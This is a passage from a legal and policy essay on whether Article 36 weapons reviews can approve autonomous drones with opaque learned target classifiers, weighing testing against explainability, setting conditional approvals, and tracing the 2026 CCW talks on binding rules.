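The word "only" is doubtful, because a mortar crew can learn how widely its shells scatter by firing them on a range, without studying ballistics. Hughes also accepts that forces could use these algorithms lawfully in "some very narrow circumstances". His conclusion is therefore easier to defend as advice about risk than as a statement of what the law already forbids.

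The ability to recognise context is a separate condition from explainability. Engineers might fully explain a decision as a response to a barrel above a pair of tracks, but the drone would still attack a howitzer whose crew was trying to surrender.

Hughes seems more relaxed in his 2020 thesis. He writes that an autonomous weapon could pass review only if it had been shown to reliably recognise at least some lawful targets. The reviewer could then authorise it for targets of the same kind, even if it could identify only basic shapes such as tanks and artillery pieces. The howitzer drone might well pass on that basis.

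A few pages later, however, Hughes warns that some algorithms are too complex for people to understand, and that a reviewer who cannot "understand or adequately test" a weapon should not pass it. He cites his own 2019 chapter here, so he probably had not abandoned it. The thesis also has a wider subject, autonomous weapons of every kind, including those that follow rules written by engineers, and Hughes says he discusses the problems of particular programming methods only where relevant. So he was mostly treating different cases, and the texts don't show that he changed his view about deep learning.

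Hughes's remedy became milder. The chapter makes explainability a condition of use, whereas the thesis says the reviewer "could" require it. Taken literally, the words cannot "understand or adequately test" describe a reviewer who can do neither, which leaves room to approve an opaque weapon on good tests. But Hughes's reason is that a reviewer who doesn't know how the system works can't give commanders adequate guidance, which suggests that good tests aren't enough. The passage leaves it unclear whether he thinks testing can replace understanding.

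In the thesis he also says that algorithms cannot incorporate context at all, which would make the exception in his 2019 conclusion impossible to satisfy. He relies on people to consider context instead. The reviewer restricts the weapon to certain missions and can require commanders to judge for themselves whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

### The argument from foreseeability

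Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, make a more careful argument. They work at the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, and they accept that the laws of war do not regulate opacity directly. They reason as follows:

1. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require people to act on what they can reasonably expect an attack to do.
2. Nobody can reliably predict what a fully opaque system will do in situations that its testers did not try.
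3. Battlefields keep producing such situations, and no tester can list them all in advance.
4. A state that uses a fully opaque system may therefore be unable to comply with those rules.

They write that no weapon has ever been 100% accurate and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. They want states to consider what numerical standard of reliability would be acceptable for opaque systems. But they also endorse the strict view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably.

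The argument depends heavily on the words "fully opaque". Kwik and Van Engers distinguish systems about which nobody can say anything from those whose inputs people can at least roughly rank by importance. The howitzer drone may belong in the second group, since engineers can make attribution maps for it, even if the maps are unreliable. Kwik and Van Engers also think a commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the planned attack, and that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. Thorough tests can provide much of that knowledge. The argument therefore counts against a weapon supported only by a good test score, but it doesn't show that the ministry must explain a drone it has tested in many different conditions.

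One of their examples is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One of the main causes was that the developers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know about them. With a list of those weaknesses, the operators might have prevented the deaths. An explanation of the system could have helped to produce the list, but so could more thorough tests.

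Salmanowitz (2018) points out in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an explanation would show the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, though it would not improve that ability. Testers could see which cues the weapon noticed in a simulated attack and how it handled unfamiliar ones. Her case depended on the success of a DARPA research programme. In later experiments on explanation methods, people often failed to find faults that researchers had planted, which is a reason for less optimism.

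The ICRC and the US Department of Defense also name explainability as a factor in the responsible development and use of autonomous weapons, according to Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). In *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan calls for AI explainability to become a priority again. A reviewer should take such views seriously, but naming explainability as a factor does not make it a condition of approval. The ICRC's proposal for a new treaty also concentrates on banning unpredictable weapons, and an opaque weapon can still be predictable.

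### The argument that prediction is enough

Wood, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of war, thinks that these institutions may overrate explanations. He argues:

1. To use a weapon responsibly, people must be able to predict how it will behave where they intend to use it.
2. Training, testing and familiarity can give them that ability even if nobody can explain the weapon's decisions.
3. Responsible use therefore does not require an explanation.

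He adds that nobody could read an explanation while a drone like the howitzer drone was flying without human oversight. Before the flight, engineers could only list the factors that might affect its decisions, and the list would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. If a person supervises the weapon, a poor explanation may mislead them when they have only seconds to decide. His example is Rudin's two near-identical heatmaps of a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

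Wood's historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed. The example shows that understandable software is not enough to prevent disasters, but it doesn't show that a reviewer can do without an explanation when the software is opaque.

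Wood's complaint about long lists applies to explanations of individual decisions, but the reviewer wants a more general explanation. "This drone tends to select vehicles standing in mud" is short and would tell a commander a great deal. Wood also thinks that explanations for engineers "ought to be incorporated to the greatest extent possible", because they help to find and repair faults. Most of a weapons review takes place while engineers are still doing that work. A reviewer can therefore ask for an explanation before the weapon is used and still accept Wood's doubts about explanations on the battlefield.

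He points out that forces have used autonomous weapons without explainable AI for decades. Ships' close-in defences, for instance, select incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading. Neither makes something a military objective, so forces are evidently allowed to use weapons that rely on indirect signs. But the crew knows those signs and can ask which civilian aircraft share them. It could do the same with a template written by an engineer, but not with a learned classifier, whose signs it doesn't know.

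Wood takes the legal argument further in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review in December 2025. There he argues that critics of autonomous weapons ask for more than distinction demands:

1. Distinction governs how people direct attacks. It does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians, which no bomb can do.
2. A commander who knows a weapon's limits can direct it at a military objective and keep the expected civilian harm within the rules on precautions and proportionality.
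3. A weapon that sometimes selects civilians can therefore be lawful to use, provided it is predictable enough for the particular mission.

Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with between five and ten civilians working inside. The target is so important that proportionality would allow up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. He concludes that a commander with this choice must use the drone.

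Wood calls a core part of this argument controversial. Most people would say that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near the target, whereas the drone picks civilians as targets. He replies that a drone is not an agent. Only the commander attacks, and the commander aims at the headquarters with either weapon. This reply is fairly persuasive when the commander has already identified a building as military, but it's weaker for the howitzer drone, which searches an area for a gun that may already have left.

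The headquarters example also depends on more than a test score. The commander can expect three to five mistaken deaths because somebody has learned that the software confuses mops with rifles. Tests could reveal this without anyone examining the network. But Wood wants commanders to ask whether the weapon is likely to target civilians and, if so, "in which situations and why?"

### Soldiers, dogs and medicines

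Wood is right that the law can't require anyone to predict exactly what an autonomous drone will do in an unmapped tunnel. He answers the worry about this unpredictability by comparing the drone to a soldier. Armies send soldiers to fight, although nobody can read a soldier's brain or say in advance exactly what a soldier will do in that tunnel.

The comparison between a recruit and a classifier fails when conditions change. A recruit who can tell a howitzer from a crane in July can almost certainly do so in December, because she knows what guns and cranes are for. People also have a lifetime's experience of what confuses other people, but very little of what confuses a classifier. After an attack, a court can ask the soldier why she fired and compare her answer with the evidence. Her answer may be mistaken or dishonest, but she is legally responsible for the decision, which a drone can't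 be. Armies don't put recruits through a weapons review, partly because the law can hold soldiers to account individually.

Wood prefers a comparison with combat dogs. By training with one dog for a long time, a handler learns when it is likely to misbehave, although neither of them can explain its decisions. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own pet, Buddy, and doubts that a stranger could do so from a written description. This is a good example of familiarity predicting behaviour better than a theory would.

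But a handler usually stays close enough to watch the dog and call it back. Nobody watches the howitzer drone after launch, and each drone that attacks destroys itself. A closer comparison would be a dog that carries a mine and looks for a tank by itself. Hughes lists anti-tank mines strapped to dogs as an example of weapons whose effects are too uncontrollable to be lawful. Wood himself says the law has a gap on animal combatants, so dogs are a weak legal precedent for drones.

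Every howitzer drone carries an identical copy of the classifier, which makes it unlike both soldiers and dogs. This helps with familiarity, since anything the operators learn about one copy applies to all of them. It also means that the copies share their errors. Compare 100 observers with 100 drones that each see one crane of the same model:

| | Chance of no mistakes | Chance of 100 mistakes | Average number of mistakes |
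|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, each with a separate 1% chance of mistaking the crane for a howitzer | 37% | practically zero | 1 |
| Drones, with a 1% chance that the shared classifier always mistakes this model | 99% | 1% |1 |

Both groups make one mistake on average, but only the drones could plausibly attack 100 cranes. Real drones would see the cranes from different angles, so their errors would not match perfectly. But an average error rate still describes a fleet of copies much less well than it describes a group of people.

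Medicines are a better comparison for someone who thinks good tests are enough. Regulators can approve a medicine on trial results before anybody knows how it works, and doctors had used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered its main mechanism in 1971. Pills of the same medicine are as alike as copies of a classifier, so the comparison holds even though the copies share the same errors.

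A medical trial is convincing largely because researchers assign patients at random to the medicine or the alternative. The two groups are then alike on average, so a clear difference in their health is probably due to the medicine. An ordinary set of howitzer photographs lacks this safeguard because armies choose where to park their guns. Engineers could add it by assigning vehicles to backgrounds at random. If the drone still selected only howitzers, the reviewer could rule out a simple reliance on those backgrounds without examining the network's internals.

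Medicines and drones differ more after approval. Patients' bodies stay much the same from year to year, but an enemy can repaint its guns as soon as it learns how the drone behaves. Doctors can examine a patient who has a bad reaction, whereas a drone may destroy its own camera along with its victim. Patients also usually take a medicine for their own benefit. A farmer on a tractor who is mistaken for a target gains nothing from the drone and never agreed to the risk, which is a reason to demand a lower error rate, though not necessarily an explanation.

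### Who answers for a mistake?

If the drone kills the farmer, the state has to keep it from happening again and, for the most serious violations, prosecute those responsible. Kwik and Van Engers argue that opacity obstructs both. Every other copy of the classifier will have the same fault, and unless investigators can find out why the drone selected the tractor, they won't know which other tractors are in danger.

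Kwik and Van Engers accept that a state can withdraw a weapon if it cannot find or correct the fault. The duty to prevent repetition therefore doesn't strictly require an explanation. A ministry could buy an opaque weapon and accept that one bad error might force it to withdraw the whole fleet, which might be hard in the middle of a war.

Prosecution is more difficult, because criminal courts usually ask what the accused knew or intended. The International Criminal Court sets a high standard. The accused must have meant to cause the violation or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who could not have foreseen the attack on the tractor has a good defence. The classifier's opacity could protect the people who designed, bought and launched the drone, and might even discourage them from learning more about how it behaves.

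Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem with *US v. Coscia*, a 2017 American appeal about a trader whose software placed false orders to manipulate a market. The judges found that he had intended this, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with that function. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee doubts that the prosecution could have succeeded without that testimony. If the trader had only told a learning program to maximise profit and it had learned to place false orders, intent would have been much harder to prove.

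Salmanowitz expects explanations to help trace responsibility to whoever delegated the task to the weapon. Test records can do some of this too. If a report showed that the drone selected half of all tracked cranes as targets, and a commander who had read it sent the drone to a building site, a prosecutor would not need to know what happened inside the network. An explanation would add most when the mistake was unlike anything in the tests, but the commander is also least likely to be to blame in that case. The explanation would therefore probably do more to prevent further deaths than to secure a conviction.

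Accountability is a good reason for a ministry to insist on explainable weapons, but a weaker ground for the reviewer to refuse approval. Article 36 concerns whether using the weapon would break the law, and the difficulty of a later prosecution does not make that use unlawful. The state also has a duty to punish violations, but that duty concerns what it does after a violation. A lawyer could argue that the article includes this duty because it covers every rule of international law that binds the state, though this stretches the text.

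### What the two sides disagree about

Kwik and Van Engers do not claim that the law prohibits opacity as such, and they agree with Wood that forces must understand a weapon well enough to judge its risks. They differ more on when somebody has to make that judgement. Kwik and Van Engers want developers and reviewers to do most of the assessment before the weapon enters service, whereas Wood concentrates on the commander's decision about each mission. The commander using the howitzer drone depends on what the reviewer found out, so Wood's approach needs a good review too.

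The main disagreement is about how far test results carry over to the field. Wood assumes that developers act in good faith, test the weapon in the widest possible range of situations and look hard for faults. He thinks an opaque weapon tested this way will be generally predictable, though it may still surprise people. Kwik and Van Engers doubt that anyone can test such a system completely, and they expect real inputs to differ from the training data. The evidence favours them for untested conditions, since radar classifiers lost much of their accuracy when researchers changed the ground around the vehicles.

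An explanation would not necessarily reveal what the tests miss. The available explanation methods miss many faults, and some produce convincing pictures that have little to do with how the classifier decides. Kwik and Van Engers, who argue that tests leave too much unknown, and Wood, who distrusts these explanations, can both be right.

On the better reading of the law, people must know enough about how the drone behaves to judge where its use would be lawful. They may get that knowledge from tests, explanations or both. If randomised trials covered the operating conditions, a reviewer who refused approval because there was no explanation would be adding a rule that states have not agreed to. A high score in trials that covered fewer conditions would not justify the same conclusion.

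Even perfect test results would leave one disagreement. Suppose the drone never made a mistake in its operating conditions, but engineers then discovered that it ignored the guns and recognised the weave of the camouflage nets over them. Wood would have no reason to object, and Kwik and Van Engers would have little reason to, because everyone could foresee what the drone would do. Hughes would still want software that understood the context of its decisions. The treaty gives little support for this demand, since forces have long used weapons that rely on indirect signs of a target. The discovery would matter most to the commander, who would know to check whether local farmers covered their hay with the same nets.

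## What can a reviewer approve when the evidence is partial?

A reviewer with partial evidence can approve a weapon with conditions. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so the reviewer can approve its use in the circumstances that the evidence covers and withhold approval for the rest.

Suppose the howitzer drone has had only its original test, which produced 5 false alarms on 1,000 civilian vehicles. The developers took every picture with the drone's own camera, over dry farmland in daylight, between June and August. They flew between 100 and 500 metres up and pointed the camera down at 30 to 60 degrees. None of the pictures shows a tracked crane, a town or snow. Some of the engineers' attribution maps highlight the ground around the howitzers, but nobody has changed the ground to see whether the scores change.

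### Conditions for the howitzer drone

This evidence could support an approval with the following conditions:

| Condition | Doubt it answers |
|---|---|
| The drone attacks only this type of howitzer | Nobody has tested how well it tells other weapons from civilian machines |
| It searches only open farmland, away from towns, building sites and museums | It might select a tracked crane, or a howitzer on display |
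| It flies only in summer, in daylight and over dry ground | Its scores may depend on the ground or the light |
| It uses the tested camera, heights and angles | It may make confident mistakes from other viewpoints |
| The commander expects no more than nine civilian vehicles during the search | The true false-alarm rate may be about twice the observed one |
| It takes off within 30 minutes of a confirmed sighting and searches for at most 20 minutes | The howitzers may leave, and civilians may arrive |
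| Forces launch a few at a time and film each attack from a second drone | Every copy would repeat the same mistake |

The approval lists what the drone may do, and everything else stays unapproved, because a list of exclusions, such as "not over snow", would only cover problems somebody had thought of. If the classifier relies on a shortcut nobody has found, it probably did so in the summer tests too, so the measured error rate already reflects it. But the same shortcut could cause many more false alarms in October.

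The limit of nine vehicles follows from the test result if the forces will accept an average of at most 0.1 false alarms per search. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 1.05%, and 0.1 / 0.0105 is about 9.5. The commander has to count every vehicle expected during the search. A road that carries 30 vehicles an hour would by itself exceed the limit in a 20-minute search, because ten vehicles would pass the camera.

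The time limit matters even with only nine civilian vehicles in the area. If the howitzers have left and the false-alarm rate is at its upper bound, the drone has a 9% chance of selecting at least one of the nine. If the howitzers are still there, the chance of an attack on a civilian vehicle is lower, because the drone may find a howitzer first.

The developers can build some of these conditions into the drone, such as a timer and a minimum height. They can also program a perimeter, but it works only while the drone's position fix is accurate. The drone at Zaporizhzhia apparently killed three people after a navigation failure. The reviewer should therefore ask for a margin between the perimeter and the nearest houses, and for tests with satellite navigation jammed.

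### Human confirmation and the commander's instructions

A reviewer could approve the drone for busier areas if a person had to confirm each target. Suppose trials showed that an operator watching the camera would reject four of the five false alarms. That would leave one error in 1,000, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.47%, so the limit could rise from nine civilian vehicles to 21. But the howitzer drone has no radio link, so this condition would require a different version. The reviewer should insist that this version flies on without attacking if the link fails. In a war with heavy jamming, that rule would prevent many attacks, which is a large part of why armies want drones that need no link.

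The operator also has to catch the classifier's mistakes. People tend to trust a machine's suggestion, a habit known as automation bias, so an operator who sees a box labelled "howitzer, 0.95" may approve it too readily. The trainers could measure this by adding pictures of tractors, labelled the same way, to the operator's feed. If operators approve most of the tractors, the reviewer shouldn't give their confirmation much weight.

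The commander needs instructions that set out the limits of the evidence as plainly as the rules. For the howitzer drone, they might read:

- **Tested:** one type of howitzer and ordinary civilian vehicles, over dry farmland, in summer daylight.
- **Not tested:** tracked cranes, drilling rigs, towns, night, rain, snow and wet fields.
- **Expected mistakes:** about 1 in 200 civilian vehicles, possibly 1 in 95, and unknown for anything not tested.
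- **Not understood:** the ground around a vehicle may affect whether the drone selects it.
- **Before launch:** confirm the howitzers are still there and count the civilian traffic.

A commander has to be able to check each condition. They can check "do not use over wet fields" by looking at the fields, but they cannot check "do not use where the classifier may rely on the background" without seeing inside the classifier. Even when the commander meets every condition, they still have to judge whether the particular attack is proportionate.

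### When the approval no longer applies

An approval for one version of the drone in one set of conditions expires when either the version or the conditions change enough. States that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change in its behaviour may matter legally. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, similarly says that states should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant" because it invites permissive readings.

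The coalition's objection has some merit for learned classifiers, because nobody can tell how significant a retraining is without testing the result. A good compromise would be to require tests after every change, and a full legal review if the tests reveal new behaviour. Suppose the retrained drone again recognises 980 howitzers and raises five false alarms, but the old version mistook five vans for howitzers and the new one mistakes five combine harvesters. The totals are the same, but a commander using the drone at harvest time would face a different risk. The engineers should therefore compare the two versions' results picture by picture.

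If the developers change the sensor, they would have to repeat the trials before the reviewer could rely on the old error rates, even if the classifier's parameters stay the same. For example, a sharper camera may not make the classifier more accurate, because it learned from the old camera's pictures, including their blur and noise.

Moving the drone to a new theatre, for instance from Ukrainian farmland to a desert, changes the civilian vehicles, the ground and the light. The existing approval doesn't cover the desert, even though nobody has modified the drone. The enemy can cause a similar problem by repainting its guns. If crews report that the drone has started to ignore howitzers and select other things, the forces should suspend its use until somebody has tested it against the new paint.

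### Weapons that keep learning

The howitzer drone's parameters are frozen, but some future weapons may adjust theirs in service. A reusable version of the drone, for example, might drop a small bomb, return to base and update its parameters after each flight. Because reviewers cannot examine every update in advance, many lawyers favour repeated reviews in the field. Reviewers would approve the drone's initial state for a limited set of situations, then monitor it and reassess what it had learned.

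Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If a drone learns something dangerous on Monday and the next review is on Friday, it may spend four days attacking in ways that no reviewer has approved. Repeated reviews satisfy the article only if each one covers the drone's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next. The reviewer therefore has to limit the learning, shorten the time between reviews, or do both, depending on how much legal risk the changes could create.

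On this argument, a weapon that learns does not need a fresh review if it only finds better ways to pursue the same goal and does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, it could learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target without another review. It would need one if it learned to attack closer to civilians than the original review had assumed, even if that destroyed more targets.

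This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a classifier. Suppose that after a month the drone recognises 99% of howitzers instead of 98%, while its false-alarm rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.8%. Its goal is the same and it has become better at finding howitzers, but among 400 civilian vehicles it would now select 3.2 on average instead of 2. The same parameter updates produced both effects. Nobody would know about the rise in false alarms without testing the drone on civilian vehicles again.

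Some kinds of learning are much easier to bound in advance. If the drone can only raise its decision threshold above 0.8 and cannot change its other parameters, it will never select an object in a given picture that the approved version would have ignored. The reviewer has no comparable guarantee if the drone can change all its parameters. The government experts' draft would have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. But a drone could keep to its assigned target type and area while learning changed which objects it classifies as howitzers.

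Field reviews also have practical problems. If 50 drones learn separately, the ministry soon has 50 different classifiers to review, perhaps close to the front and without the engineers who built them. It would be safer to collect the footage at base, retrain one classifier, test it and install the approved version on every drone. The drones would adapt more slowly, but the reviewer would know which classifier they were using.

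### What states require of themselves

The United States has some of the most detailed public rules. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. If engineers change the weapon after its operational tests, they must verify and test it again.

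The directive requires less explanation. Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and others must be able to audit the methods, data sources and documents behind it. The howitzer drone's developers could probably meet this standard with good records of how they trained the classifier, even if they could not say what it responds to.

The United Kingdom's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, puts into practice principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Systems must be demonstrably reliable, and the relevant people must appropriately understand both the systems and their outputs. Because it mentions outputs, this wording comes closer than the American wording to requiring an explanation, but "appropriately" leaves the ministry to decide how much understanding is enough. British reviewers follow the same general practice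 as other states for changes after approval.

Australia published an account of its review process in 2018 and, as Buchan notes, intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. It has also tried to get other governments to share their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025 with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, following meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024. Government experts at the Geneva meeting described how their countries review autonomous weapons.

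Such accounts describe procedures, but governments rarely publish completed reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether a reviewer ever refused a weapon because nobody could explain its classifier, or what error rate a ministry accepted. The experts' draft encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. That would help ministries set up a review process, but it probably wouldn't produce the test results outsiders need to judge one.

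### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. After three years of talks, the group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The elements are not a treaty and create no new obligations.

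The December 2025 draft covered much of a reviewer's work. Under the draft, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons with realistic simulations, and ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, which is similar to the conditions for the howitzer drone. The draft prohibited the use of a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.

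States changed parts of this text before adopting it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version does not refer to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

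The December draft hadn't contained the words "predictability" or "explainability" either. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, reported that some participants wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The words were evidently restored in a later draft and then removed again. Part of the idea survived in other words, so their removal matters less. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the group's chair describing an agreed requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

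That wording is slightly weaker than the December version, under which states should ensure that people do understand the weapon. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the final session, the chair explained the change by saying that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. For the howitzer drone, good test results and clear instructions might meet the agreed requirement without an explanation of the classifier.

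On the same day the chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons. Under the corresponding paragraph in the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing or buying autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion leaves a gap at the stage where a review is most useful, since a ministry can reject a weapon more easily before buying it in large numbers.

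The elements would cover the howitzer drone even though a commander chooses the target type. According to the United Nations transcript, just before the final session the chair recorded the group's understanding that a system still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack. Türkiye then stated that each state would conduct the legal reviews in the text according to its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it was making clear that the new text did not bind it to Article 36.

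### The dispute over binding rules

At the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

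Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says around 100 countries support binding rules within a fairly short time. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

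The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report, describes an American proposal to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead. Türkiye had also said in September that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument. China's position was less definite, as at the preparatory meeting it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

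The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as The Straits Times reported in March 2026 in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. They are right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, but it leaves open how much a state must test a learned classifier and what its reviewer must understand. A treaty could settle some of this for the states that joined it, but it would do much less about the weapons of the powers that refused.

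The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. It repeated its call for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest, as Anews reported. In August the ICRC (2026) had also proposed that forces use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, meaning things that are military in themselves. Under those rules, the howitzer drone would probably remain lawful in the conditions its developers had tested, but a drone that seeks propane tanks would not, however well it recognised them.
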